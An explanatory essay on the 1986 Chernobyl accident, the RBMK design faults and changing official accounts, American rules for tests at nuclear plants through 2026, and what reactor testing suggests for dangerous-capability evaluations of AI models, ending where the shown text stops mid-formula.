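On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine began shutting down their reactor for maintenance. During the shutdown they planned to test whether a slowing turbine could drive the cooling pumps during a power cut, a safety feature that had not yet worked properly. They started the test at 1:23 the next morning, and within a minute the reactor exploded. By the official count that year, 31 plant workers and emergency responders died and 135,000 people had to leave their homes.

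The official explanation of the accident changed substantially between 1986 and 1992. *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), known as INSAG-1 after the group of safety experts who wrote it, mainly blamed the operators, based on what Soviet specialists had told a meeting in Vienna. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), or INSAG-7, the same group withdrew several of its charges against them and put more weight on the reactor's design. The annexes to INSAG-7 include two Soviet investigations from 1991, the more detailed of which is by a state commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

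### What the turbine was meant to do

If a large pipe broke and the station lost its outside power at the same moment, diesel generators would have to run the emergency pumps, but diesels take time to start. In 1976 the reactor's designers proposed bridging the gap with the turbine's momentum. A turbine and generator spinning at speed ω hold the energy

E = ½Iω²

where I is their moment of inertia, and they can go on supplying electricity for a while after the steam stops. The difficulty is the voltage, which depends on the speed multiplied by the strength of the generator's magnetic field. As the machine slows, a regulator has to strengthen the field to keep the pumps running.

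Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 before anyone had tested whether its slowing turbine could supply a suitable current for long enough. A 1982 test at Unit 3 had shown that the turbine there could not. Engineers modified the regulator and tried again in 1984 and 1985, but it still needed work. The 1986 programme called for connecting four of the main cooling pumps to the slowing turbine and isolating the emergency core cooling system so that it would not push water into the circuit.

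Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which published his account of the accident. The chief engineer authorised the staff to isolate the emergency cooling. According to INSAG-1, electrical specialists initiated the test, and the plant's own safety group never formally approved it. People assumed that an electrical test could not affect the reactor.

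The Shteynberg commission thought this assumption was wrong, because the test changed the power supply to the main pumps and interfered with the protection system. It thought the programme should have gone to the designers and the regulator for approval, although national rules did not require this. The other Soviet group pointed to plant rules that required outside approval for any change affecting nuclear safety. Those rules would have sent the programme to outside experts only if someone at the plant had first recognised that it affected nuclear safety.

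### A reactor that boiling could speed up

The RBMK core was a stack of graphite seven metres high and nearly twelve metres across. Water boiled as it rose through about 1,660 fuel tubes, and the steam went straight to the turbines. The graphite was the moderator, so the water's main effect on the neutrons was to absorb them.

This did little harm in a new core. Operators put about 240 extra absorbers among the fresh fuel to hold down its reactivity, and the void coefficient was negative. As the fuel burned up, they removed the absorbers, water became a more important absorber, and the void coefficient turned positive. By April 1986, Unit 4 had one extra absorber left. Losing all the water would have lowered a new core's reactivity by about 2 dollars, but raised the reactivity of a core with well-used fuel by 4 to 5 dollars, and one dollar is enough to make a reactor prompt critical.

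The designers had calculated that as the cooling water became less dense, reactivity would rise by 2 dollars and then fall below zero, so a reactor that lost its coolant would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave a rise of about 5 dollars, with no later fall to shut the reactor down.

Low power made the effect stronger. At the RBMK's pressure, a kilogram of steam takes up about 20 times as much room as a kilogram of water. If a fraction x of the mass has boiled, and steam and water move at the same speed, then steam fills a fraction

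α = x / (x + (1 − x)/20)

of the tube. When the first 1 percent of the water boils, steam fills about 17 percent of the tube. Near full power, where roughly 15 percent has already boiled, boiling another 1 percent fills only a little over 1 percent more. A small rise in power therefore made far more difference to the reactivity at low power than at high power.

According to INSAG-1, the overall feedback became positive below about 20 percent of full power. The Shteynberg commission found that before the accident nobody had calculated or measured the void coefficient below 50 percent power, and the designers had set no lower limit on power.

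### Xenon and the reserve of rods

A reactor at reduced power also fills up with xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Most of it comes from the decay of another fission product, iodine-135. It disappears by decaying in turn or by absorbing a neutron:

dX/dt ≈ λ_I I − λ_X X − σφX

Here I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, λ_I and λ_X are their decay rates, φ is the flow of neutrons, and σ is a measure of how readily xenon absorbs them. When the power drops, φ drops at once, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps turning into xenon for hours. Operators have to withdraw control rods to make up for the neutrons the xenon absorbs.

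The operating reactivity margin was the amount of reactivity that the control rods in the core were suppressing, expressed as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. The normal value at full power was 26 to 30 rods. Below 26, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

No dial in the control room showed the margin, and no alarm sounded when it fell too low. A computer about 50 metres away calculated it from some 4,000 readings, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG-7 and about five according to Dyatlov, who adds that the method was useless while conditions were changing. The staff thought the limit was meant to leave them enough rods to keep the power even across a very large core. Their instructions did not mention that it was also meant to ensure that a scram would work.

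### Rods that could raise the power

When an operator pulls a control rod out of its channel, water fills the space and absorbs neutrons. To prevent this, the designers hung 4.5 metres of graphite below the absorbing part of most rods. When such a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it. At the start of a scram, the absorber entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there, but the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and raised reactivity there. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so pushing out the water took about three seconds.

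The effect did little harm when many rods were already partly inserted. Calculations after the accident showed how a scram depended on the margin.

| Margin at the start of the scram | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Falls strongly |
| About 15 rods | Falls by less than 1 dollar in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Rises during the first eight seconds |

Even a successful scram took 18 seconds to insert the rods fully. After the accident, the Soviet report to the Vienna meeting still argued that the large number of rods made up for how slowly they moved.

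### From full power to 200 megawatts

| Time | Heat output | Margin | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 1:06 a.m. | 3,200 MW | 31 rods | Power reduction begins |
| 7:10 a.m. | 1,500 MW | 13.2 rods | Reactor held at about half power |
| 2:00 p.m. | About half power | Not recorded | Staff isolate emergency cooling; grid controller asks for a delay |
| 11:10 p.m. | About half power | 26 rods | Power reduction resumes |
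| 26 April, 12:28 a.m. | 500 MW, then 30 MW | Unknown | Power collapses |
| 1:22:30 a.m. | 200 MW | About 8 rods | Value calculated after the accident |

The operators knew that the margin on the first morning was 13.2 rods, which was below the limit. They also knew that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, and Dyatlov concludes that the true value was at least 15. The Shteynberg commission still counted the low margin as a violation, but found that it did not contribute to the accident.

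In the afternoon the grid controller needed Unit 4's electricity, so the plant delayed the test. The emergency cooling stayed isolated for more than 11 hours, about nine of them at half power. It could not have prevented the explosion, but INSAG-7 treats the long isolation as a sign that protective systems were taken lightly at the plant. INSAG-7 also attributes the trouble that followed partly to the long period at half power. By late evening, however, the xenon had passed its peak and the reactivity margin had recovered to 26 rods, so most of the trouble came from later events.

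At 12:28 a.m. an operator was switching between two automatic control systems when the power fell to 30 megawatts. INSAG-1 calls this mishandling, but later investigators could not establish the cause, and Dyatlov told them the control system had not worked properly. Xenon built up again because there were hardly any neutrons to remove it. The operators had to pull out more rods to raise the power, and by about 1 a.m. they had it steady at 200 megawatts.

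It is unclear whether the rules allowed the operators to raise the power again. They could raise it after a partial reduction, but after a brief shutdown from this power level they needed a reactivity margin of 30 control rods. The rules defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power, without specifying whether this meant the neutron level, which had reached zero on the recorder, or the heat output, which had not.

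The operators knew that the reactor was at 200 megawatts and that the test programme called for at least 700. They could not see how the power was distributed within the core, because the detectors inside it did not work properly at such low power. The other detectors were beside the core at mid-height, but the chain reaction had become concentrated near the top and bottom.

At 1:03 and 1:07 the staff started the two spare main pumps, so all eight were running. The water now entered the core only about 3 degrees below boiling, and 200 megawatts was just enough to heat that much water to its boiling point. The tubes therefore held almost no steam except near the top, and a little extra heat could produce a lot of it.

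According to INSAG-1, the computer then clearly warned the operators that their reserve of rods had gone, and they went ahead anyway. The Shteynberg commission found that the control room never received the figure. The computer had only stored the readings on tape, and engineers at the Smolensk power station worked out the margin of 8 rods after the accident. INSAG later thought an operator probably knew that the margin was shrinking but not what it was. Dyatlov admits that the staff made a mistake in overlooking its fall below 15 rods, but they had no way of knowing that a low margin might turn a scram into an explosion.

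### Thirty-six seconds

At 1:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. The turbine slowed, and the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15 percent over the next 35 seconds. A little more of the water boiled, but the automatic control rods kept the power steady, and Dyatlov recalled that the control room was quiet.

At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why. Dyatlov says that the staff had agreed beforehand to use the button to shut the reactor down once the test was under way, and that nobody seemed worried.

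Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. In the commission's reconstruction, the rods shifted the chain reaction into the bottom two metres of the core, where some of the fuel overheated and broke up. The commission relied here on Japanese tests, in which fuel began to disintegrate after absorbing 220 calories per gram and exploded into small pieces at 320. RBMK fuel was not identical to the fuel tested, but the commission thought it would fail in much the same way.

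The hot fragments boiled the water around them and burst several tubes. Water then flashed to steam across the core, which raised the reactivity. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes, but more burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the core. As the plate rose, it tore the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down. Dyatlov heard two explosions a second or two apart.

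### Charges that INSAG withdrew

The Soviet experts in Vienna had not mentioned the fault in the control rods. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce such a violent power rise from boiling alone, so they suggested that the scram itself had added reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. INSAG then re-examined the alleged violations.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
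|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| The staff disabled the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the scram that follows the loss of both turbines | The rules required this at low power; the scram might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
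| They disabled the scram for a low water level | They left it at a lower setting, a technical violation, but it still worked |
| They ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade this, though the flow in some pumps was too high |
| They let the margin fall below 15 rods | A real violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

According to INSAG-1, the staff should have let the reactor scram automatically when the test began. Given what was later learned about the control rods, a scram at that point would probably have caused the explosion 36 seconds earlier.

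INSAG still criticized the operators, most harshly for changing the test on the spot. When the staff could not return the reactor to 700 megawatts, they "did not stop and think" but altered the test conditions to suit the state they had reached. INSAG thought they should have halted the test until somebody had reviewed the change. Regulators later tightened the approval of such tests. INSAG also thought any responsible operator should know not to run a reactor with nearly all its rods too far out to stop a power rise quickly. That criticism would apply even if the rods had not had the graphite fault.

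### What the designers had known

The Soviet nuclear industry had received two earlier warnings. On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube failed in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. The margin had been well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but the ministry's own experts recommended studying a faster emergency shutdown system to deal with the positive void effect. The industry did not install one until after Chernobyl. Dyatlov says that the Leningrad accident led to the limit of 15 rods, but operators elsewhere never learned what had really happened there.

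In late 1983, start-up measurements at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 revealed the fault in the rods. In December the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK programme, warned the designers that a scram might add reactivity and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The designers wrote to all the RBMK plants in 1984 that they intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150, but the limit never entered the operating instructions and nobody explained the danger to the operators. Apparently many people believed that the conditions that made the fault dangerous would never occur.

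After the accident, engineers made most of the corrections quickly. They put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each RBMK, raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods, and replaced the rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite. They also set a lower limit of 700 megawatts for steady operation and added 24 fast rods that enter the core in under 2.5 seconds. The Shteynberg commission took these changes as evidence against the official version, since there would have been little reason to rebuild the reactors if the operators alone had been at fault.

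The term "safety culture" also comes from this accident. In INSAG-1 it refers mostly to the way people run a plant, and appears next to a call for disciplinary measures. By 1992 INSAG was also applying it to designers, ministries and regulators. This broader meaning fits the evidence better. Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants, so their character cannot explain why the accident happened there.

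### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov went to prison in December 1986 and was released in October 1990 because of poor health. In Nuclear Engineering International, he argues that the rundown did not influence the accident and that the reactor's design was its "sole reason". He points out that plants had often run eight pumps after repairs and that the pumps kept delivering water until the power surged. He also argues that the reactor would have exploded even if the staff had cancelled the test and pressed the shutdown button.

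He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but much of the evidence about the rundown supports him. The Shteynberg commission found no rise in power before the scram. Soviet and American calculations agreed that the slowing pumps had added very little reactivity. But INSAG still thought in 1992 that the falling flow had been at least partly responsible for what followed.

The institute that designed the reactor disputed the role of the rods. It accepted that they had shifted the power downwards but calculated that this alone could not have damaged the fuel. It concluded that something else must have happened, such as pumps drawing in steam, though it had an interest in that conclusion. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect did not contradict them. The Shteynberg commission added that nobody had produced quantitative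 proof of another trigger in four years of trying.

The recorded data were poor. The plant's main recording program had stopped three times in the last hour. It did not store the reactor's power or reactivity, and it tracked only nine of the 211 control rods. The staff had installed fast recorders for the test, but these measured electrical equipment.

By 1991 three Soviet groups had built three-dimensional models of the first seconds of the accident. In all three, the scram caused a power surge near the bottom of the core. The peak was 3.5 times the starting power in one model, about 9 times in another and about 80 times in the third, or about five times the reactor's full power. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the scram began.

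Small uncertainties about the starting conditions greatly changed the results. In one study, changing the initial power distribution by no more than 20 percent altered the number of critically overheated fuel assemblies from 5 to 40. The Shteynberg commission thought serious damage to three or four was enough to destroy the reactor. The models therefore support the explanation but cannot reconstruct the explosion in detail. They were more useful for checking the repairs, since all three showed the modified reactor shutting down quickly from the same starting state.

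INSAG doubted that the exact trigger mattered much. In the state the reactor had reached, a failed pump or a burst tube near the bottom of the core could have set off a similar accident.

### In what sense the test caused the accident

Without the test, the operators could have shut the reactor down from about 760 megawatts, with a margin of around 24 rods, and the scram would probably have worked. The Shteynberg commission thought the reactor might also have survived the test at the planned 700 megawatts, but nobody had done the calculations. The test therefore contributed to the accident mainly by giving the staff a reason to keep the reactor running after the power collapsed.

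Once the operators had raised the power again, stopping the test was dangerous too. INSAG's advice to halt a test that departs from its plan is sound, but the usual way to shut down an RBMK was to press the scram button. The Shteynberg commission believed that a scram at any time after about 12:30 a.m. would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. Inserting the rods a few at a time might have been safer, but the operators had no reason to think they needed to.

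A reactor could also have reached this state without any test. After some disturbances on the electricity grid, the rules required operators to reduce power to 200 to 300 megawatts, enough for the plant's own needs. The Shteynberg commission estimated that if a reactor started at full power with a margin of 26 rods, the margin could fall below 15 within about an hour of this reduction. Shutting the reactor down at that point could have caused the same kind of accident.

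Dyatlov is therefore probably right that the rundown mattered little, but "sole reason" goes too far. The design made the reactor explosive in a state the operators had helped create by changing the test and letting the margin fall. Before the EBR-II team switched off their reactor's pumps 23 days earlier, they had compared their predictions with a long series of milder tests, but nobody had analysed how an RBMK would behave at 200 megawatts with its rods withdrawn.

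## Rules for tests at operating nuclear plants

Soviet rules relied on the Chernobyl plant to recognise that its test needed outside review. American plant owners also decide whether outside review is needed, thousands of times a year, because no regulator could review every test and repair beforehand. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) defines which tests an owner may approve alone and which need the agreement of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also covers changes to equipment and procedures. The rule dates from 1962, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments*.

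### How an owner decides

Proposed tests are compared with the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and calculates how it would behave in an accident. The online text of the rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a test "not described" in that report as any activity that uses equipment outside the bounds of its design or in a way that is inconsistent with the report's analyses. Routine tests, such as starting an emergency diesel generator every month, are normally already covered, and the staff follow the existing procedure.

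For any other test, the staff check whether it would break the technical specifications, the binding operating limits attached to the plant's licence. If it would, the owner needs a licence amendment. If not, they screen the test to see whether it needs a full evaluation, which consists of eight questions. The owner must still get an amendment if the test would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident or an important equipment failure happens, or in how much harm it does (four of the questions);
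- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a new result (two questions);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products, such as the fuel cladding;
- depart from the calculation methods in the safety analysis.

If every answer is no, the owner may run the test without the NRC first approving the test or the answers. The owner must record the reasons for its answers and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors stationed at the plant can see the list of planned tests.

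### The 1999 revision

The older version of the rule required approval if a test increased the probability or consequences of an accident at all, or reduced a margin of safety. The Federal Register (1999) published a revision that allowed minimal increases and replaced the vague "margin" criterion with the questions about barriers and calculation methods. In a letter published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency's outside safety advisers, the ACRS, wanted to allow minimal departures from a method too. The final rule did not allow this, but it lets owners change part of a method if the results are essentially the same or more pessimistic.

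Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC in 2000 puts numbers on "minimal". For example, a change may use up a tenth of the gap between the radiation dose calculated for an accident, D, and the legal limit, L:

new dose ≤ D + (L − D)/10

Each change is measured from the dose left by the previous one and can use up to 10% of the remaining gap between that dose and the limit. After n changes, as little as 0.9ⁿ of the original gap can remain, which is less than half after seven changes. An owner can never exceed the limit this way, but could use up much of the gap without needing approval for any single change.

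### A turbine rundown under the American rule

Suppose the owner of an American nuclear plant proposed a test like Chernobyl's, in which a slowing turbine would power four main cooling pumps while the emergency cooling system was isolated.

| Question | Likely answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break the operating limits? | Yes, because the emergency cooling is off at power | A written limit |
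| Does the safety analysis cover it? | No | The staff's reading of the analysis |
| Could the pumps fail more often? | Probably, as the voltage falls | The staff's engineering judgment |
| Could it cause a new type of accident? | Yes, in an RBMK at low power | Whether the staff know about the danger |
| May the crew continue at 200 megawatts instead of 700? | Not without a new review | Whether the crew stop |

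American limits on disabling emergency cooling would block the Chernobyl test as planned. They typically let an owner take one of two duplicate emergency cooling systems out of service for a short time. If both are out, the operators must begin shutting down the reactor within about an hour. Chernobyl's emergency cooling stayed isolated for more than 11 hours, but this did not cause the explosion. If the owner left the emergency cooling connected, these limits would no longer block the test, and the dangerous part of it would remain.

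From then on, the rule depends on the plant judging its own test correctly. The Chernobyl staff considered theirs an electrical test, so they could have answered no to all eight questions. American plants reduce this risk by having supervisors from several disciplines review tests that affect nuclear safety.

If the answer to any question is yes, the owner must wait for the NRC's approval. According to IChemE, the Chernobyl management sent its plan to the government regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as permission. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a lack of reply would not count as approval. Even a proper review might have missed the fault in the control rods unless it had included the designers, who knew about it.

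No prior review could have stopped the crew from changing the test during the night. American plants allow temporary changes to a procedure on the spot only if they do not alter its intent. This rule depends on someone on the shift recognising when a change would alter the intent.

### What American regulators concluded after Chernobyl

In April 1989 the NRC's *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (NUREG-1251) concluded that American rules needed no immediate changes. It relied on the Soviet account of 1986, including several accusations against the operators that the IAEA's experts later withdrew. This weakens the comparison between Soviet and American discipline. The argument from reactor design is stronger, since American reactors generally have a negative void coefficient.

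The NRC staff were less satisfied with how owners applied 10 CFR 50.59. Inspections and audits had found tests and changes that owners should have sent to the NRC but had not, sometimes because they had defined the safety question too narrowly. The written evaluations also varied in quality. A month after the accident, the NRC had asked the industry to develop better criteria.

The staff also recommended considering whether the tests the NRC itself required were worth their risks. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, equipment and design faults had caused the reactor to cool too quickly during a test. But without the test, the faults might have gone unnoticed.

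NUREG-1251 distinguishes two legitimate reasons for bypassing a safety system. Technicians may need to switch off one of several duplicate channels to test or repair it, and operators may need to block a signal that would interfere with a normal start-up or shutdown. For example, low pressure at full power can mean a broken pipe, but it is expected when the reactor is cooling down. The second kind of bypass must end automatically when the plant enters a state that requires the protection, and the control room must continuously indicate any protection that is off.

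Many plants also have interlocks that prevent anyone from bypassing two duplicate channels at once. The staff thought deliberate misuse very unlikely, but acknowledged that a determined operator could defeat a system by pulling fuses or adding wires. A few special tests require operators to bypass protection. These tests usually run at reduced power, with some automatic trips set lower than normal. The EBR-II team took a similar precaution by installing a substitute trip before switching off the pumps.

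Under the IAEA's requirements for operating plants, the operating organisation must carry out a specific safety review and write a special procedure for any test that existing procedures do not cover. The special procedure then needs approval under national rules. The requirements do not generally bind governments, and each country decides which tests its regulator must approve.

### San Onofre and the limits of self-review

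The best-known dispute over 10 CFR 50.59 concerned the steam generators that Southern California Edison replaced at its two San Onofre reactors between 2009 and 2011. The new generators each had several hundred more tubes and different supports, but the company concluded under the rule that these design changes did not need prior approval.

In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the two reactors, less than a year after that reactor had restarted. Inspectors found premature wear in more than 3,000 tubes across both reactors. The tubes had been vibrating against their supports and each other. The manufacturer had not foreseen this because its computer program greatly underestimated the speed of the steam. Friends of the Earth argued that such extensive changes had required a licence amendment. NRC inspectors found that the company had reviewed the major design changes as the rule required.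 The reactors never restarted.

If the inspectors were right, an owner can follow the rule and still get a badly wrong answer. The owner has to evaluate whether a failure has become more likely, and here that evaluation depended on a faulty calculation. An NRC review beforehand would have given someone else a chance to question the calculation, but might also have missed the error.

### Bringing a new reactor to full power

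A new plant has no operating record, so its owner tests it in stages, ordered to keep the possible harm small until the staff know more about it. The safety analysis describes this test programme in advance.

Before loading fuel, the staff pressurize the cooling circuit and use the pumps to heat the water to working temperature. They also start the diesel generators and run the emergency pumps. A failure at this stage can damage equipment but cannot cause a meltdown, because the reactor contains no fuel.

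Once the fuel is in, the operators approach criticality slowly. A small neutron source keeps a few fissions going, and the detectors count neutrons at a rate of roughly

C ∝ 1 / (1 − k)

where k is the multiplication factor. As k rises from 0.96 to 0.98 and then to 0.99, the count doubles each time. The operators plot 1/C as they withdraw rods or dilute the neutron-absorbing boron in the water, and extend the line to zero to predict where the reactor will become critical. If the prediction moves too far from the calculated point, they stop and find out why. NRC guidance recommends a reactor period of no less than about 30 seconds, so that power takes over a minute to grow tenfold, and a scram set to act at low power.

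The next tests take place below about 5 percent power, where the staff measure how much reactivity each group of rods controls and how temperature changes the reactivity. They then raise the power in steps, typically to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. During this process they trip the turbine, disconnect the plant from the grid and check that the plant settles as predicted.

Each step is a hold point, where the staff compare the results with written criteria before raising the power again. At many boiling water reactors, if a result misses a criterion that affects safety, the staff must put the plant in a safe condition and suspend the test until the problem is solved. If the plant merely performs differently than expected, engineers investigate, but testing may continue.

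A plant has to correct any fault found in start-up tests before the reactor goes into service. Chernobyl Unit 4 went into service even though start-up measurements had revealed the fault in its control rods. Start-up tests can miss faults that develop later, such as the RBMK's positive void coefficient, so a plant also has to repeat important measurements during its life.

### The rules in 2026

In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale through Executive Order 14300. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would change 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Owners could use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change or test caused no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also adopt some new calculation methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved their process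 for checking such methods. The agency hoped to send its commissioners a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The NRC says that risk estimates would supplement the existing safety analysis and help separate important changes from trivial ones. This is a reasonable aim, but annual risk figures are a poor guide to short tests. If a test multiplies the normal accident rate, r, by m for a time t (in years), it adds

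(m − 1) r t

to the year's risk. One hour at 100 times the normal rate adds only about 1 percent. Judging a test by the risk during the test itself would avoid this problem. The calculation also has to include the right accident, and an owner who did not know that a scram could add reactivity would have left it out.

The argument for the second change is that an owner may currently need a licence amendment just to use a more accurate program. But a program can pass a good checking process and still predict poorly. At LOFT, analysts corrected a program after one test, and it still failed to predict the fuel's early cooling in the next.

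*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists further changes the NRC proposed in September, including fewer routine reports and more flexible licensing of control-room staff. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits ACRS reviews to new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. Concentrating on new designs should save time, but it gives the committee fewer chances to notice a hazard in a proposal that looks ordinary.

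A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), reports that 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are under revision. It supports more efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has adequately studied how the changes would together affect safety. It also requests the written objections of NRC staff.

### Test reactors outside the NRC's control

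The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise non-commercial ones, including demonstrations (American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026)). The Trump administration has expanded the departments' role in authorising new designs. Executive Order 14301 set a goal for three reactors in an Energy Department programme to become critical by 4 July 2026 (Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*).

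In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on using test data and analyses from such reactors in applications for commercial licences. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that good applications of this kind will make the agency's reviews more efficient. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

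The case for the rule is strongest for very small reactors, because the demonstration can be the same size as the commercial product. Engineers then avoid the scaling problems that made it hard to apply results from Semiscale and LOFT to large plants. One objection is that the Energy Department both promotes and authorises the technology. Combining those roles helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission.

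The executive order refers to designs that have been shown to "function safely", but a year of normal operation provides almost no evidence about rare accidents. The NRC learns much more from a demonstration if the operators have also stopped the pumps or cut off the heat removal, measured the feedback, and compared the results with predictions made beforehand.

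## What reactor testing suggests for testing dangerous AI capabilities

Like reactor engineers, companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models cannot test for serious harm by letting it happen. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could break into computer networks by itself, they use substitute tests called dangerous-capability evaluations. In 2026 several of these tests affected people and organisations outside the laboratory, as some reactor tests had.

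### What the tests measure

These models write text and code, and many now work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An ordinary benchmark measures how often a model completes a set of tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation should instead measure how much closer the model brings a particular person or group to causing a particular harm.

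How much a model helps someone cause harm depends on what they already have. A model that explains uranium enrichment is almost no help to a novice without centrifuges, but it might save time for a state that already has scientists and factories. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the harm, the people who might cause it and the obstacle that the model removes, and to compare the model with the tools those people could use anyway.

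Evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do. Released models have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests or that block risky actions. These safeguards would hide what the model can do, so evaluators switch many of them off. Reactor staff do much the same when they bypass an automatic trip for a test, and in both cases the protection is missing if the test goes wrong.

### What AI researchers have borrowed from reactor safety

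In December 2024 Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields to see what AI could learn from their testing. In their report in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the nuclear engineers Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues distinguish prescriptive rules from performance-based rules. Prescriptive rules tell designers how to do things, while performance-based rules limit the risk and let designers choose the method. Under both, tests are an objective way to show that a plant complies. The American cooling rule of 1973 combined the two by setting a maximum temperature and dictating how to calculate it.

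In *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, Microsoft concludes that strict testing before use, as in nuclear power, gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt, and that early choices are hard to undo. The 1973 limits, still in force half a century later, are an example. Microsoft recommends that AI testers specify exactly what they are measuring, follow common technical standards, and produce results that decision-makers know how to use. It also recommends testing whole products as well as the models inside them.

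Two other groups have tried to adapt the calculations. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the method that nuclear engineers use to estimate core damage frequency. They add three techniques:

- Assessors work through a list of the model's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, so that they do not consider only the dangers people already talk about.
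- They trace chains of events from each of these to a harm in society, working both forwards and backwards.
- They place the likelihood and severity of each chain in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. The bands are sensible given the lack of data, but the uncertainty grows quickly with each step in a chain. If three steps must all happen and the probability band for each spans a factor of ten, the highest possible answer is a thousand times the lowest. Even Rasmussen's reactor study, which had failure data for many parts, understated its uncertainty.

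*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimates of probability with some requirements that must be met whatever the estimates are. The paper recommends the same combination for AI. It suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance.

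Touzet and colleagues also criticize AI companies for mostly publishing scores for what their models can do. Such a score is an input to a risk calculation, like the pressure in a pipe, and does not give the probability or size of a harm. The fixed requirements are harder to carry over to AI because nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

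### Testing one part of the hazard

The closest AI equivalent of a separate-effects test is an experiment on one step towards a harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports one such experiment in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core series of tasks, a result CSIS also reports.

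An earlier study, cited by CSIS, had looked more worrying. People without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol if they used an advanced model instead of the internet alone. For example, if 20 percent could do it with the internet alone, 54 percent could do it with the model. But writing a protocol is only one step, and the novices in the laboratory also had to carry one out by hand. Testing more of the steps gave a different result, as it often did with reactors.

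The laboratory result is only partly reassuring about novices using those models. If only one novice in 20 could finish unaided, about four people in a group of 76 would succeed. The group with AI would then need about 12 successes for the difference to be statistically significant, so a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The trial also used harmless tasks, and because its participants were beginners, it cannot show how much a trained biologist would gain. It tested models from mid-2025, and later models are more capable. LOFT's designers had a similar problem when commercial plants changed their fuel cladding during construction, but they had years to adjust.

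### Extrapolating from weaker models

Developers want to predict what a model will be able to do before they finish training it, so that precautions are ready in time. They extend the trend from earlier models, as the SPERT team extended its curves from milder power excursions to more violent ones.

These trends can be steep. CSIS cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Small errors in timing therefore matter. If the doubling time were four months, a model that arrived six months ahead of trend could handle tasks nearly three times as long as expected.

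Even a smooth trend can produce a sudden change in what a model can accomplish. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, it completes the task with probability

s⁵⁰

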